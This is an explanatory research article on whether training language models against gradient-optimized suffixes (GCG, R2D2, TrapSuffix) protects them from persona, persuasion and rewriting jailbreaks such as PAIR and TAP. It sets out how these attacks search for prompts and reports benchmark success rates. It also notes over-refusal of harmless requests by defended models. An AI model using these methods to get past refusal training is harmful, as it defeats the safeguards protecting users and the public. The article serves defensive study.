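# Does training against optimized suffixes protect language models from human-written jailbreaks, and the reverse?

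## What are optimized suffixes and semantic jailbreaks, and how is transfer between them measured?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. A model first learns to predict text from very large collections of documents, some of which contain harmful material. Developers then train it further, typically on human preferences between answers or on feedback from another model, to follow instructions but refuse requests for things like malware or help with a crime. The part of this later stage that teaches the model to refuse is called refusal training. Afterward, the model will usually refuse a direct request, which is a harmful request with nothing added.

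Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, define a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer, accurate or not, to a forbidden prompt by submitting a modified version of it. They propose two reasons why such attacks work. One is competing objectives: a prompt can make the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its safety training. The other is mismatched generalization: safety training uses far less varied data than the first stage of training, so the model can handle some inputs that it never learned to refuse. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the same two failure modes and tests mismatched generalization by combining attack techniques, on the hypothesis that a model can resist each technique alone but fail against the combination.

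Optimized suffixes are strings, usually unreadable, that a search algorithm finds and appends to a request. Semantic jailbreaks are readable prompts that work through their meaning, for example by using a persona, a fictional frame, or an argument. Training a model against one kind may do little against the other if safety training protects only against attacks similar to those it included.

### How the search for a suffix works

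The standard algorithm for optimizing suffixes is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. The paper's experiments used 20-token suffixes.

GCG optimizes a suffix to make the model begin its reply with a short phrase that agrees to help and repeats the request. It targets this opening rather than a particular harmful text because many different answers would count as success. The assumption is that harmful content is the most likely continuation of such an opening. Repeating the request is important because, if the target were only a first word of agreement, a suffix could reach it by changing the subject to something harmless.

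Write $x$ for the whole prompt, suffix included, and $t_1, \dots, t_H$ for the tokens of the target opening. The search minimizes the loss

$$L(x) = -\log p(t_1, \dots, t_H \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

A low loss means that the model gives the target opening a high probability. The difficulty is that tokens are discrete, so the algorithm cannot nudge a suffix slightly in a better direction as it could with the pixels of an image. It can only swap one token for another, and there are far too many possible swaps to try them all. GCG therefore uses the gradient to draw up a shortlist and the model itself to choose from it:

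1. For each position in the suffix, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that encodes the current token. This gives a rough linear estimate of how each possible replacement would change the loss. Keep the 256 most promising replacements per position.
2. Draw 512 candidate suffixes at random from these shortlists. Each candidate differs from the current suffix by one token.
3. Run the model on all 512 and compute the real loss of each.
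4. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and start again. The published runs used 500 rounds.

The "greedy" in the name refers to the last step. AutoPrompt, an older method, works almost the same way but picks a single position in advance and tries replacements only there. To get one suffix that works on many requests, Zou and colleagues summed the gradients and losses over 25 requests, adding a new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model from Meta, the resulting GCG suffix succeeded on 84% of 100 requests that the search had not used, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt's suffix.

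GCG needs the model's weights to compute gradients. It also takes a lot of computation. Running 500 rounds of 512 candidates requires 256,000 evaluations per suffix, and *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, puts the time at 20 minutes per attack on a 7-billion-parameter model with one A100 processor. Anyone who wants to train a model against fresh suffixes has to repeat this computation many times or find a way around it. Later suffix attacks mostly change GCG's objective, prompt template or optimizer, and *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) still treats GCG as the foundation of suffix attacks.

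### Three groups of semantic jailbreak

Human templates are the oldest group. A person writes a fixed text, often telling the model to play a character without rules, and anyone can insert a harmful request into it. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, on Discord, on prompt websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks were long, averaging 555 tokens, and are hard to filter by topic because most were close in meaning to ordinary role-play prompts.

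Persuasion prompts have no fixed template. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, drew 40 techniques from social science research on persuasion and grouped them under 13 strategies. The techniques include appeals to evidence, authority, emotion and time pressure. A language model rewrites the harmful request using one of them. Zeng and Lin's team distinguish these prompts (usually abbreviated PAP) from role-play and fictional frames, which they think still treat the model as something that follows odd instructions, whereas a persuasion prompt gives it reasons. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy built for detecting jailbreaks, also makes persuasion its own category.

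Rewriting attacks add feedback from earlier attempts. In PAIR, which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) described in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, an attacker model writes a candidate prompt, the target model answers, and a judge scores the answer. If the attempt fails, the attacker receives the prompt, answer and score and writes a new version. The published set-up runs 30 such conversations in parallel with at most three rounds each, so PAIR uses at most 90 queries per request, against GCG's 256,000, and it needs no access to the weights. TAP works similarly but organizes the attempts as a tree. Rewriting attacks overlap with the other groups, since PAIR's instructions to the attacker suggest logical appeal, appeal to authority and role-play.

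It would be a mistake to group the three as "human-style" attacks and report one average, as shown by Mazeika and colleagues' figures for the June and November 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each number is the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Attack | June 2023 version | November 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 21.3 | 33.0 |
| Human templates | 24.5 | 2.8 |
| Persuasion prompts | 15.4 | 11.3 |
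| PAIR | 46.8 | 35.0 |
| TAP | 47.7 | 39.2 |

The templates almost stopped working between the two versions, while the rewriting attacks became only modestly less successful. In the later version, a request inside a template succeeded much less often than the same request undisguised, most likely because the template itself had come to trigger refusals. Shen and colleagues found that after the same update, about 71% of the templates they tested succeeded less than 10% of the time, but changing a tenth of the words in the most effective ones brought their success rate back up from 47.7% to 85.7%. So the update had protected the model more against particular wordings than against role-play in general. The ordering is similar for GPT-4 Turbo, also from November 2023, with success rates of 2.6% for templates, 11.1% for persuasion, 33.0% for PAIR and 36.4% for TAP.

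*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has features of both categories because it produces optimized prompts that read like ordinary text. It uses the same loss as GCG, the log-probability of an agreeable opening, but replaces the gradient-guided swaps with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts from a handwritten jailbreak, uses a language model to generate variations, scores them by the loss, then recombines sentences and swaps words among the better ones. The resulting prompts pass filters that catch GCG suffixes by their improbable wording.

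*MixAT* (2025), a paper on a training method that mixes attack kinds, classes AutoDAN with the readable, prompt-level attacks, which it defines as searches over rephrasings of the request. It defines token-level attacks as searches over strings appended to the request. Test results on at least one model also suggest that AutoDAN belongs with the readable attacks. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests against Llama 2 7B Chat, GCG succeeded on 32.5% of attempts, AutoDAN on 0.5% and human templates on 0.8%. Evolving handwritten prompts does not seem to help much where the originals fail. On the weaker Vicuna 7B, however, AutoDAN succeeded on 66.0% of attempts, close to GCG's 65.5% and well above the plain templates' 39.0%.

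Zou and colleagues found readable fragments in some of their optimized suffixes. One fragment amounted to a request that the model begin by agreeing, a trick people also use when writing jailbreaks by hand. The two families differ more in how the prompts are produced and what most of their text looks like than in whether the text has meaning.

### Two meanings of transfer

Most papers on suffixes use "transfer" for an attack that moves between models. A researcher optimizes a suffix on a model whose weights are open, then tries it on another. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco. For 86.6% of test requests to GPT-3.5, at least one of their suffixes worked, compared with 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. They suspected that the GPT-3.5 result was high partly because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Chao and colleagues got weaker results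 with GCG suffixes that had succeeded on Vicuna, with success rates of 57% on GPT-3.5 and 4% on both a later version of GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, however, reports that a GCG suffix is inherently transferable even when it was optimized on one model and one request. Transfer appears to depend on the suffix, the pair of models and the number of attempts.

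Universality is a separate property, meaning that one suffix works on many requests to the same model. Ben-Tov and colleagues made 1,200 suffixes for Google's Gemma 2 2B, each optimized for a single request, and tested them on 741 other requests. Most worked on more than 2% of these requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%.

From here on, "transfer" means transfer of protection unless the text says otherwise. Protection transfers when a model trained on one kind of attack also resists a kind that the training left out. This differs from the transfer of an attack, in which a suffix optimized on one model also works on others. Either kind of transfer can occur without the other. For example, training against suffixes might teach a model to resist role-play even if those suffixes fail on every other model.

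### Attack success rate and relative reduction

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR). An attack produces several prompts for a harmful behaviour, the model answers each one, and a judge decides whether each answer shows the behaviour. ASR is the percentage of answers that do. A stricter measure, at-least-one ASR, counts a request as jailbroken if any attack in a set succeeds on it. It is never lower than the ASR of the best single attack on the same requests, and it is often higher. For the undefended Llama 3 8B, *MixAT* reports an ASR of 82.5% for the strongest attack and an at-least-one ASR of 90.0% across all attacks.

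An ASR is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured. Zeng and colleagues report that persuasion prompts broke Llama 2 7B Chat more than 92% of the time in ten trials, while Mazeika and colleagues report 2.7% for persuasion prompts on the same model. Both figures can be right because the set-ups differed. Zeng and colleagues allowed repeated attempts with different techniques, and they had fine-tuned their rewriting model on prompts that had already worked. That model was not public, so Mazeika and colleagues prompted an ordinary model instead, used five techniques, and averaged over all attempts. The two studies also used different requests and judges.

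The choice of judge alone can greatly change the measured attack success rate (ASR). Early work often searched replies for stock refusal phrases and counted any reply without one as a success. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) did this, following Zou and colleagues' list of phrases. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 prompts and replies. The phrase-matching judge counted 23% of the failures as successes and missed 16% of the real successes. Llama Guard, a model for classifying unsafe text, counted only 7% of the failures as successes but missed 47% of the real successes. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with phrase matching, the permitted length of the reply could shift ASR by up to 30%, and they fixed it at 512 tokens.

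To compare protection across attacks that start from different levels, the natural figure is the relative reduction:

$$\text{relative reduction} = \frac{\text{ASR before} - \text{ASR after}}{\text{ASR before}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has an ASR of 60% under optimized suffixes and 50% under semantic jailbreaks before it is trained against either. One copy is then trained against suffixes and another against semantic jailbreaks. Testing both copies on both kinds of attack gives four results.

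| | Tested on optimized suffixes | Tested on semantic jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on optimized suffixes** | ASR 6%, reduction 90% | ASR 40%, reduction 20% |
| **Trained on semantic jailbreaks** | ASR 45%, reduction 25% | ASR 10%, reduction 80% |

The cells where the training and test attacks match (90% and 80%) only show that training worked against its own kind of attack. The other two cells measure transfer, which is (50 − 40) / 50 = 20% from suffixes to semantic jailbreaks and (60 − 45) / 60 = 25% from semantic jailbreaks to suffixes. Transfer in this example is small in both directions.

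The relative reduction is unstable when the starting ASR is tiny. Human templates succeed on 0.8% of attempts against Llama 2 7B Chat, so a 50% reduction from there would be a change in only a handful of replies. Some judge errors also distort it. If a judge misses half of all real successes both before and after training, the relative reduction stays the same. But if it counts some failures as successes, the measured ASR stays above zero even when the model never complies. With the phrase-matching error rates above, a model that went from complying 60% of the time to never complying would appear to go from about 60% to 23%, a reduction of 61% instead of the true 100%.

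### What a fair comparison needs

ASR can fall after suffix training even if the model learned nothing from the suffixes. Suffix training also trains the model to refuse the harmful requests the suffixes are attached to, and a model can learn from those requests alone. Measuring transfer therefore requires a control, which is the same starting model given the same amount of training on the same harmful requests, but without jailbreaks. Suppose the control in the invented example has an ASR of 54% under suffixes and 40% under semantic jailbreaks. The suffix-trained model also had 40% under semantic jailbreaks, so its apparent transfer of 20% came entirely from ordinary refusal training. The model trained on semantic jailbreaks had 45% under suffixes, 9 points lower than the control, and only that difference could be called transfer.

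The natural comparison for R2D2, the model that Mazeika and colleagues trained on GCG suffixes, is Zephyr 7B, whose makers tuned it for helpfulness but did not train it to avoid harmful answers. Zephyr complied with about 65% of direct harmful requests and R2D2 with 14.2%, so much of what R2D2 learned may have been to refuse harmful requests in general.

Reporting the ASR on direct requests is useful for measuring how much the jailbreak adds. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of their forbidden questions without a jailbreak and 68.5% on average with one. Many of those questions were about topics such as political lobbying or legal advice, which the model refused inconsistently even without a jailbreak. A separately trained control is still needed to measure how much protection a defender could have had without any jailbreaks in the training data.

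Over-refusal can look even more like transfer. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero against every attack, so a table of relative reductions would show perfect transfer in both directions. A test of protection therefore has to include harmless requests, preferably some that sound alarming, such as how to "kill" a computer process. *MixAT* reports that R2D2 scores 30.0% and 33.6% on two measures of compliance with harmless requests, compared with 100% and 98.8% for undefended Zephyr. A model can look robust to persuasion partly because it refuses reasonable requests too.

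Tests of a defended model have to use new attacks. A precomputed attack is made for one model and then replayed on others. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), for example, generated five persuasion versions of each of 200 HarmBench requests, and anyone could run the resulting 1,000 prompts against any model. Such sets take little compute to run and make models easy to compare. But a defended model can pass just because the old prompts are no longer suited to it, while a new search would still find prompts that work. A re-optimized attack runs the search again on the defended model.

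GCG suffixes optimized against other models succeeded on R2D2 0.0% of the time, and suffixes optimized against R2D2 itself succeeded only 5.5% of the time. Suffixes from other models are sometimes the stronger test. On Orca 2 7B, a Microsoft model, they succeeded 60.1% of the time, compared with 46.0% for suffixes optimized against Orca itself, perhaps because they were optimized over many requests and four models at once. The safest practice is to run both tests and rely on the higher success rate.

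What counts as re-optimizing depends on the attack. GCG, PAIR and TAP use the target's behaviour to guide their search, so rerunning them on the defended model is enough. Human-written templates have no search to rerun, and the simplest persuasion prompts are rewritten once without querying the target. For these, the equivalent is to have a person or a model reword the prompt after seeing it fail, as Shen and colleagues did when they changed a tenth of the words. A table that compares re-optimized suffixes with unchanged templates from 2023 will tend to make protection against semantic jailbreaks look better than it is, because only the suffixes were adapted to the defended model.

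## How is a model trained against gradient-searched suffixes?

To train a model against optimized suffixes, a developer needs suffixes that work on the current model, and every update to the weights can make the old ones useless. *Baseline Defenses* tried fine-tuning on a fixed set of harmful prompts in 2023, and Mazeika and colleagues count the result as negative. Searching again at every update would keep the suffixes current, but at the early-2024 speed of 20 minutes per suffix on an A100, finding eight new suffixes for each of 500 updates would take about 1,333 GPU-hours, or a week on a machine with eight A100s. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) still calls it computationally infeasible to scale adversarial training to modern language models, partly because of the repeated search over tokens.

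### R2D2

Mazeika and colleagues' method, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), saves time by not finishing the searches. It keeps a pool of 180 test cases and improves them a little at a time while the model trains. Each case consists of a harmful request with a suffix, plus the agreeing opening that the suffix should produce. One iteration has four steps:

1. Draw 8 cases at random from the pool.
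2. Run 5 rounds of GCG on each, using the model's current weights, and keep the improved suffixes in the pool.
3. Compute two losses on the 8 updated cases and a third on ordinary conversations.
4. Update the weights to reduce the sum of the three losses.

After every 50 updates, R2D2 also resets 20% of the pool, which keeps the suffixes varied.

Write $x$ for a request with its suffix, $t$ for the agreeing opening and $r$ for a fixed refusal. The two losses on the attacks are

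$$L_{\text{away}} = -\log\bigl(1 - p(t \mid x)\bigr), \qquad L_{\text{toward}} = -\log p(r \mid x).$$

Minimizing the away loss lowers $p(t \mid x)$, which GCG tries to raise, and minimizing the toward loss makes the refusal more likely. Suppose a suffix has raised the probability of the harmful opening to 0.6, and the refusal has a probability of 0.2. The away loss is then $-\log 0.4 \approx 0.92$ and the toward loss is $-\log 0.2 \approx 1.61$. If training brings the opening down to 0.01 and the refusal up to 0.9, the losses fall to about 0.01 and 0.11.

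At that point, halving the probability of the opening again, to 0.005, would reduce the away loss by only another 0.005, so this loss matters mainly for suffixes that currently work. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) tried this form in their own method, which perturbs the prompt's embeddings, but could not get a model that was both robust and useful. They instead minimized $\log p(t \mid x)$, which drops by 0.69 every time the probability halves, however small the probability already is, so they added a cut-off to stop training from pushing it down indefinitely.

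The third loss is the utility loss, $-\log p(y \mid u)$, where $u$ is an ordinary prompt and $y$ a good reply to it. Mazeika and colleagues took these pairs from UltraChat, a public dataset of conversations. Without this loss, a model could do very well on the other two by refusing everything.

Mazeika and colleagues used R2D2 to train Mistral 7B, a base model without safety training, for 500 iterations. This took 128 GPU-hours (16 hours on eight A100s), about a tenth of the estimate for fresh searches. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for five rounds of GCG, and a full attack of 500 rounds needs a hundred times as many. They estimate that R2D2 takes 299 times as much computation as their own method, but they assume 2,000 iterations with batches of 256. The gap would be much smaller with the settings Mazeika and colleagues report.

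Each suffix in the pool gets surprisingly few search steps. The whole run contains 500 × 8 × 5 = 20,000 steps, or about 111 for each of the 180 places in the pool. An individual case gets fewer because of resets. Nine resets happen before the last iteration, and each restarts 36 cases, so the 20,000 steps are spread over about 504 different cases, or about 40 each. The model is also updated about 22 times between one visit to a case and the next.

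Even so, the trained model resists much longer searches. When Mazeika and colleagues ran GCG against R2D2, the search could not reach a low loss and rarely found a suffix that worked, so training on partly optimized suffixes was apparently enough to produce this resistance. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability and general knowledge, R2D2 scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own instruction-tuned model.

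Mazeika and colleagues also tested R2D2 on semantic jailbreaks, including human templates, persuasion prompts, PAIR and TAP. The improvement was smaller for PAIR and TAP than for suffixes, and they suggested that training may need to include several kinds of attack.

### Training on short suffixes

Another way to save computation is to search for shorter suffixes. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that to resist suffixes of length $M$, a model only needs training on suffixes whose length grows like $\sqrt{M}$.

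They prove a version of this for a much simpler system than a chatbot. It is a transformer with one layer of linear attention, which reads $N$ worked examples of a linear regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. In place of a suffix, the attacker adds $M$ more examples and shifts the inputs of each by up to a fixed distance. If training uses $M_{\text{train}}$ such examples and the attacker later uses $M_{\text{test}}$, the prediction error is at most

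$$O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2 \cdot \frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions of each input. Only the last term depends on the suffix lengths, through the fourth power of $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$. If the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, doubling the training length keeps the bound where it was.

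The proof assumes that neither suffix is much longer than the original prompt and that the permitted shift grows with $\sqrt{d}$. It also assumes that training starts from weights of a special form and continues forever. Training minimizes an upper bound on the attack's damage, because the damage itself was too hard to analyse. The result gives a growth rate with unknown constants, so $\sqrt{120} \approx 11$ does not imply that training on 11-token suffixes is enough against 120-token ones. The result is also only an upper bound on the training suffix length needed, so it cannot show that shorter suffixes would fail.

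The experiments are therefore the more important evidence. Fu and colleagues trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens. Their loss raises the probability of one of four stock refusals, with a weight of 0.2, and of good replies to ordinary instructions, with a weight of 0.8. It has no away term. Each of the 125 updates used 8 suffixes, and GCG searched for each suffix over 150 rounds of 64 candidates. The total of 9.6 million candidate evaluations is close to R2D2's 10.2 million, but Fu and colleagues used fewer suffixes and searched longer for each. Training Vicuna 7B took 10.2 hours with 5-token suffixes, 13.8 hours with 20 tokens and 20.4 hours with 50.

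They then attacked the models with new suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens, sampled ten replies per prompt and counted an attack as successful if any of the ten was harmful. For GCG, the attack success rate rose with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. Results were mixed for suffix algorithms not used in training. On Llama-3-8B, the correlation was 0.26 for BEAST and zero for GCQ, although training still kept both attacks' success rates at or below 50%.

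A further test on the larger Vicuna 13B shows the effect of length most clearly. The figures are GCG success rates in percent.

| Training | 5-token attack | 20-token attack | 60-token attack | 120-token attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| 5-token suffixes | 11 | 30 | 55 | 68 |
| 20-token suffixes | 12 | 11 | 6 | 7 |

The ratio from the theory fits these numbers fairly well. The success rate is 11% at a ratio of 0.45 (5-token training against 5-token attacks) and similarly low, at 7%, at a ratio of 0.55 (20-token training against 120-token attacks). It is 68% at a ratio of 2.19 (5-token training against 120-token attacks).

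Fu and colleagues also tested two semantic jailbreaks on two of the models. One was DeepInception, a fixed role-play template. On Vicuna 7B its success rate fell from 76% to 39% after training on 5-token suffixes, and to zero with 20 tokens or more. On Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 89% to zero at every training length. The other was PAIR, which can rewrite its prompts when they fail, and it did better:

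| PAIR success rate (%) | No training | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84 | 53 | 42 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71 | 20 | 25 | 26 |

These are large reductions, but most of the drop comes with the shortest suffixes, and longer ones add little or nothing. If learning to resist suffixes had helped against PAIR, training on longer suffixes should have helped more. A simpler explanation is that the models learned to refuse the harmful requests themselves, which were the same at every suffix length. The experiment can't confirm this because it has no control trained on those requests without suffixes. It also doesn't measure over-refusal directly. Fu and colleagues found that the quality of ordinary answers fell, though the trained models still won about half or more of their comparisons with Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

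### Setting traps for the search

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, do without a suffix search during training. They try to change what an attacker's search will find. They choose a set of trap tokens that are rare in ordinary text, generate a random suffix $S$ for each harmful question, and make a copy $S'$ in which trap tokens replace some of the originals. Let $A(S)$ be the attack loss, the same quantity that GCG minimizes. Besides a utility loss, the training has four terms:

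- $\max(0,\ A(S') - A(S) + 0.42)$ makes the trap version look better to the attacker than the random suffix, by a margin of 0.42.
- $2.0 - A(S')$ raises the attack loss of the trap version, so that a search that ends there does not get a harmful answer.
- A term on the gradients makes a trap token look like the best replacement, which matters because GCG uses gradients to draw up its shortlist.
- A term on the replies makes a harmless answer without refusal phrases more likely than the harmful opening when a trap token is present. Some attacks stop as soon as the refusal phrases disappear, so they stop too early.

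The margin term lowers $A(S')$ and the next term raises it. While the margin is not yet met, these effects cancel and the two terms sum to $2.42 - A(S)$, so training can reduce the sum only by making the random suffix less effective. Once the margin is met, only $2.0 - A(S')$ remains, and training makes the trap version less effective too. Much of the protection may therefore come from something like an away loss on random suffixes, with the traps as an addition.

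Du and colleagues tested five attacks on three models, with 100 requests each. The average attack success rate fell from 53% to about 1%. The paper's abstract says below 0.01%, which seems to treat the fraction 0.01 as a percentage. However, they count a jailbreak as defended if its suffix contains a trap token, since a provider could then trace it. If every harmful answer counts as a success, 124 of the 1,500 attempts succeeded, or about 8%. Of these, 91 came from one attack, Transfer, which succeeded in 30% of its 300 attempts, and all 91 were traceable. The harmful questions for both training and testing came from JailbreakBench, a set of 100 requests, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other requests.

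Du and colleagues tested whether GCG could succeed by avoiding the traps, using 25 requests on Qwen2.5-7B. The attack failed every time, even when it excluded all the trap tokens and ran for 4,000 rounds. But GCG had succeeded only 28% of the time on this model before the defense, compared with 89% for Transfer. The researchers did not test a version of Transfer that avoids the traps.

TrapSuffix is not meant for purely semantic jailbreaks, and AutoDAN was the only attack tested that produces readable prompts. AutoDAN's success rate fell from between 29% and 61% to at most 1%. This is weak evidence that the protection transfers to human-written jailbreaks, because AutoDAN stops searching once a reply contains no refusal phrases. On two of the models, every reply that ended the search was harmless. A person reading those replies would have noticed this and kept trying.

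### What the losses teach about meaning

R2D2's away and toward losses depend only on the probabilities of two strings, the agreeing opening and the refusal. A model can reduce both losses by detecting that a request is harmful, but also by detecting unreadable text or a style of wording that the training requests share. The utility loss does little to rule out these shortcuts because its ordinary conversations do not include harmless requests with optimized suffixes attached. Such examples would train the model not to refuse a request merely because it has a strange suffix.

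R2D2 also refuses most direct requests, so it did not rely on unreadable text alone. But it seems to have picked up on wording. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that HarmBench's requests tend to be commands. They found that R2D2 refused a plain command to tell a story but agreed when they asked politely. It also refused a harmful command but complied with a polite version. These are only a few examples, but they show over-refusal and failure to refuse with the same cause.

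Mazeika and colleagues describe this kind of training as restricting what a model can output, whereas adversarial training for image classifiers makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its input. The restriction would also stop personas and persuasion if it held for every prompt, but the away loss penalizes only particular openings on the prompts in the pool. A role-play prompt might get a harmful answer that begins with a line of dialogue, which the away loss does not penalize. Fu and colleagues' loss penalizes only a low probability of refusing, not harmful openings. In all three methods, the search or random sampling changes only the suffix, so the model is not trained to recognize the same request in different words.

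## Does a suffix-trained model resist persona, role-play and persuasion prompts?

R2D2, the model that Mazeika and colleagues trained on GCG suffixes, resists fixed persona templates fairly well. Persuasion prompts and rewriting attacks keep most of the success rate they have against a similar model without this training. However, a later test of R2D2 produced very different success rates for most attacks. R2D2 also refuses many harmless requests, which makes both sets of results harder to interpret.

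### R2D2 and Zephyr on HarmBench

Mazeika and colleagues published HarmBench in February 2024 because earlier papers had tested their attacks in ways that nobody could compare. They tried 18 attacks and 33 models, although not every attack on every model. Of the 510 harmful behaviours, 110 involve images. The other 400 are text and come in three types:

- 200 standard behaviours, each a single self-contained request.
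- 100 contextual behaviours, where the request refers to a passage supplied with it, such as a profile of the person to be deceived.
- 100 copyright behaviours, which ask for the text of a protected book or song.

To judge the replies, they fine-tuned Llama 2 13B Chat to copy GPT-4's verdicts. This judge agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time, compared with 69.9% for checking for refusal phrases. A reply counts as a successful attack if the model clearly tries to do what the original request asked, even if the result contains mistakes. A harmful reply about something else does not count. For copyright behaviours, a separate program checks whether the reply contains the protected text.

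R2D2 and its baseline, Zephyr 7B, share the base model Mistral 7B. Their ASRs over all 400 text behaviours, in percent, are:

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5 | 5.5 | 92% |
| Human templates | 66.0 | 13.6 | 79% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0 | 17.0 | 77% |
| Persuasion prompts | 32.9 | 24.3 | 26% |
| PAIR | 58.8 | 48.0 | 18% |
| TAP | 66.5 | 60.8 | 9% |

The text of the paper gives 5.9% for GCG on R2D2 instead of 5.5%, but this makes no difference to the comparison.

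GCG, human templates and AutoDAN add text around the request without changing it, while persuasion, PAIR and TAP reword it. R2D2 improved much more against the attacks that keep the original wording, even though human templates and AutoDAN are readable and GCG suffixes mostly aren't.

The persuasion figures are low for both models partly because rewriting a request persuasively often makes it milder. Zephyr's answers counted as harmful for 83.0% of direct requests for standard behaviours but only 31.1% of the persuasion versions. Since Zephyr rarely refuses, 31.1% is probably close to the highest rate these prompts can reach on any model. R2D2's rate was 20.7%, two-thirds of Zephyr's.

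Readable prompts written for another company's model can get past R2D2's suffix training. In a variant of TAP, Mazeika and colleagues wrote prompts using GPT-4 as the target, then replayed them on other models. The replayed prompts succeeded on R2D2 54.3% of the time, compared with 60.8% for TAP run against R2D2 itself. Replayed GCG suffixes never succeeded.

Optimizing for a target string could still push R2D2 toward a harmful answer when the search used readable prompts. In the stochastic few-shot attack, a language model writes candidate prompts, and the attack favours those that make the target string more probable when choosing examples for the next candidates. GCG also tries to make the target string more probable, but it searches over suffixes. On standard behaviours, GCG succeeded against R2D2 0.0% of the time and stochastic few-shot succeeded 47.0% of the time. The same attacker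 model succeeded only 1.6% of the time when it wrote prompts without this selection.

### Did R2D2 learn to resist templates or just to refuse?

ASR fell by 79% for human templates and by about as much, 78%, for direct requests, so the reduction for templates is not strong evidence that protection transferred from suffixes to personas. Zephyr already answered most requests without a template, so adding one hardly changed the result. Its template score is therefore a poor measure of how well templates work as a jailbreak. R2D2 could have achieved most of the reduction by learning to refuse requests that Zephyr had never learned to refuse.

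This is clearest on the standard behaviours, where the ASR for direct requests fell from 83.0% to 1.0%. Mazeika and colleagues report no control trained on the same requests without suffixes. A rough substitute is a model that had ordinary safety training and also refuses most direct requests. Qwen 7B Chat, a 2023 model from Alibaba, is about the same size. On standard behaviours, the three models had these success rates, in percent:

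| Attack | Zephyr 7B | Qwen 7B Chat | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 83.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| GCG | 90.5 | 79.5 | 0.0 |
| Human templates | 83.4 | 28.4 | 5.2 |
| AutoDAN | 97.5 | 62.5 | 10.5 |
| Persuasion prompts | 31.1 | 10.3 | 20.7 |
| PAIR | 70.0 | 58.0 | 57.5 |
| TAP | 83.0 | 69.5 | 76.5 |

Qwen refuses direct requests but often complies when the same requests are inside a template, while R2D2 rarely complies in either case. This suggests that suffix training may have added some protection against templates beyond ordinary refusal, though the two models differ in many other ways. R2D2 resists PAIR no better than Qwen does, and it resists persuasion and TAP less well. Any protection suffix training gives against these three attacks is no greater than what Qwen got from ordinary safety training.

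Zephyr is also an imperfect baseline because its training included direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, and R2D2's did not. Zephyr's makers applied DPO after fine-tuning Mistral 7B on example conversations. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, compared small models with and without DPO and found that it usually made them 10 to 40% less robust. They suggest that preference data focused on helpfulness can weaken a model's tendency to refuse. If DPO had the same effect on Zephyr, some of the difference between the two models comes from leaving out DPO, and the comparison exaggerates how much R2D2 gained from suffix training.

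### Suffixes that make R2D2 refuse

R2D2's losses leave open the possibility that it learned to refuse unreadable text, whatever the request. The contextual behaviours are a good test because R2D2 often complies with these requests when they have nothing added. The success rates, again in percent, are:

| Attack on contextual behaviours | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 86.0 | 48.0 |
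| GCG, suffixes from other models | 82.3 | 0.0 |
| GCG, run on the model itself | 90.0 | 21.0 |
| Human templates | 88.7 | 36.2 |
| AutoDAN | 96.0 | 43.0 |
| Persuasion prompts | 60.0 | 44.2 |
| PAIR | 85.0 | 67.0 |
| TAP | 91.0 | 78.0 |

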